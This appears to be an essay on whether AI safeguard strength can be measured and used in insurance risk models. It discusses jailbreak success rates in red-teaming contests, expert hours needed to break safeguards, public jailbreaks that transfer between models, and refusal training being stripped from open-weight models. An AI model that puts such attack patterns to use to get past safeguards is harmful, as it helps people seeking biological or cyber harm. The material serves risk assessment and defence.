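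Gray Swan has continued the competitions and has now tested 147 models in 19 of them. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that an October relaunch for AI agents offered $300,000 in prizes. In a round that ended on November 27, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most robust of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4 percent against the weakest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 2025 average was 3.4 percent, but the tasks and participants were different, so comparing the rounds would not show whether safeguards have improved.

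### Equal capability, different safeguards

The competition suggests that capability falls far short of determining safeguard strength, so that an analyst who knows a model's capability can still learn more by testing its safeguards. Capability could still be sufficient, because safeguards might vary without affecting harm. To find out, an analyst would have to compare models of equal capability and check whether those with weaker safeguards cause more harm. A strong relationship between safeguard strength and harm among these models would show that capability alone is insufficient.

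Nobody has the harm data for this comparison, but before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested several variants built on the same model checkpoint with different safeguards. On a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. A capability score would be about the same for all of them, so it couldn't account for the difference. The response measured here is only refusal, however, and a model that refuses a plain request may still answer a determined attacker.

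Safeguards seem to have made little difference to participants in the written biology trial. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of those with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes mostly from an automated analysis of free-text responses, so some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. Many of the questions also came from standard benchmarks and may not have looked dangerous enough to trigger a refusal. Still, if safeguards rarely hindered participants, differences in safeguard strength can't explain much of the variation in how well they did.

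These participants used models from 2025. AISI's 7-hour result is from about the same period, but it concerns requests that the developer had specifically tried to block. Safeguards may therefore matter a great deal for a few requests and hardly at all for the ordinary questions that make up most of a project.

Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends on the weakest model within reach. Suppose five equally capable models are available and every attacker uses the one with the weakest safeguards. A comparison of the five would show a strong relationship between safeguards and harm, because all the harm would involve that one model. Yet strengthening the other four would not reduce total harm. An insurer covering a single developer would care about the comparison between models, while a government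 or a reinsurer exposed to the whole market would care more about the weakest model.

This argument is weaker when one model is far more capable than the rest. Attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, so that model's safeguards limit the total harm until cheaper models catch up. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

### Intensity measure or damage function

Even if safeguards clearly changed the harm, a modeler would still have to decide where to put them in a catastrophe model. One argument for including them in the intensity measure is that they reduce the help that reaches an attacker, much as distance and soil change the shaking that reaches a building. On this view, the intensity should describe the capability that attackers can actually use. A simple way to do this would be to use the multiplier for the chance of unrestricted access that Murray and colleagues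 suggested but left out of their cyber loss model.

The other argument is that safeguards are like steel bracing in a building, because they resist an attack that has already begun and their owner can improve them. An insurer that kept them in the damage function could give a developer credit for better safeguards, or update its estimate after a fix, without recalculating how often attacks occur.

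Whether to treat safeguards as part of the insured property or part of the hazard probably depends on who suffers the loss. In the agent competition, attackers tried to turn a company's own agent against it. The agent is the insured property, and its safeguards work like bracing in a building. When someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a third party, the victim has no control over the chatbot's safeguards, so those safeguards are part of the hazard. Either treatment should give the same total risk if the model counts the safeguards only once.

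### A strength that changes without warning

Safeguard strength is unlikely to be an efficient measure by itself, because one model can have different values for different types of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives 5 hours as the effort needed to jailbreak safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found the same kind of gap within a single model. An insurer that used the biology figure for every type of misuse would greatly overestimate the protection against most of them.

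The result also depends on who does the testing. FAR.AI's dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) reported that the model was jailbroken almost immediately, yet in July FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results could be correct. A jailbreak that worked on only a few requests would not meet FAR.AI's definition of universal, and a skilled person might find a jailbreak that an automated toolkit would miss. Anthropic may also have improved the safeguards in between.

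Time also matters within a single test. Zou and colleagues warn that o3's success rate may be inflated because the model joined the competition late, after participants had practiced on the other models for weeks.

Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers no longer need to search for one, so safeguard strength can fall from hours to minutes. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the newer model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of tests. Zou and colleagues also found that attacks often transfer between models, especially those from the same developer, so one discovery can weaken several systems at once. An insurer may therefore face losses from different policyholders at the same time.

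A fix can raise safeguard strength just as suddenly. According to The Decoder, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the update.

Safeguards can also change after release, so a score from launch day may not describe the model people are using a month later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts on models already in use. Most results were flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

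These jumps matter more than the average. Suppose that 1 percent of attackers normally get past a model's safeguards, but 90 percent succeed during the 30 days a year when a working jailbreak is public and not yet fixed. If attackers are spread evenly over the year, about 8.3 percent succeed overall, and nearly nine-tenths of the successes fall within those 30 days. Halving the time to a fix would therefore prevent far more successes than halving the normal success rate. The number of hours an expert needed to get past the safeguards before launch would not measure how often such periods occur or how long they last.

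Safeguard strength barely applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse and switch off any separate monitors, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Davies estimates that these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If nearly all open-weight models have almost no effective safeguards, safeguard strength can't explain why some cause more harm than others. AISI notes early evidence that developers could instead remove certain harmful material from the training data. That would reduce what the model knows, so the effect should show up in a capability score.

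This limits how much safeguard strength could explain about the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, because many of them relied on cheap open models. Others used illegally resold access to commercial models, whose safeguards may still have mattered.

### Keeping the testers fixed

Supporters of the measure can reply that much of this instability comes from comparing different tests. If the same experts attacked every model with the same requests, time limit and definition of success, the hours they needed would form a usable scale. For those experts, at least, a model that took 8 hours to break would be twice as hard to break as one that took 4, whereas five points on a capability index have no such direct meaning.

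Luck would still affect the results. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour of searching. The natural logarithm of the search time then has a standard deviation of about 1.28, even if the expert and model stay the same. In AISI's comparison of two models, the second took about 40 times as long as the first. With only one search per model, the 95 percent interval for the true ratio would run from just above 1 to about 1,600. The ratio is weaker evidence of a real difference than the fact that the first model had a publicly known weakness and the second required a new jailbreak. If four experts searched separately and the analyst averaged the logarithms of their times, the standard error would fall to 0.64, or a factor of about 1.9.

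Experts also improve with practice, which would make later models look weaker. Retesting an older model in each round would help, as in a series of laboratory trials, provided that the developer had not changed it. An automated toolkit like FAR.AI's is easier to keep fixed, but developers can train their models to resist it. FAR.AI withholds some of its attacks and plans to update its standard as attacks evolve, so an older model would also need to be retested under each new edition.

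The strongest models also cause a statistical problem. A cost of "more than $14,000" is a lower limit, so an analyst who entered $14,000 as the actual cost could underestimate the strength of the two best models. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods for estimating survival times would work here.

Search time also leaves out how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to rate each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and its ease of use. Such ratings could complement a time scale, although AISI's universal jailbreaks already gave answers nearly as accurate as a similar model's without safeguards.

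To estimate harm from expert hours, an analyst would need to know how many attackers would keep trying for that long and how their skill compares with the experts'. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Raising the expert time from 10 minutes to 7 hours might therefore stop most of the amateurs who send false invoices in Murray and colleagues' scenarios while barely delaying a state agency. The same change could greatly reduce losses in one scenario and leave them almost unchanged in another.
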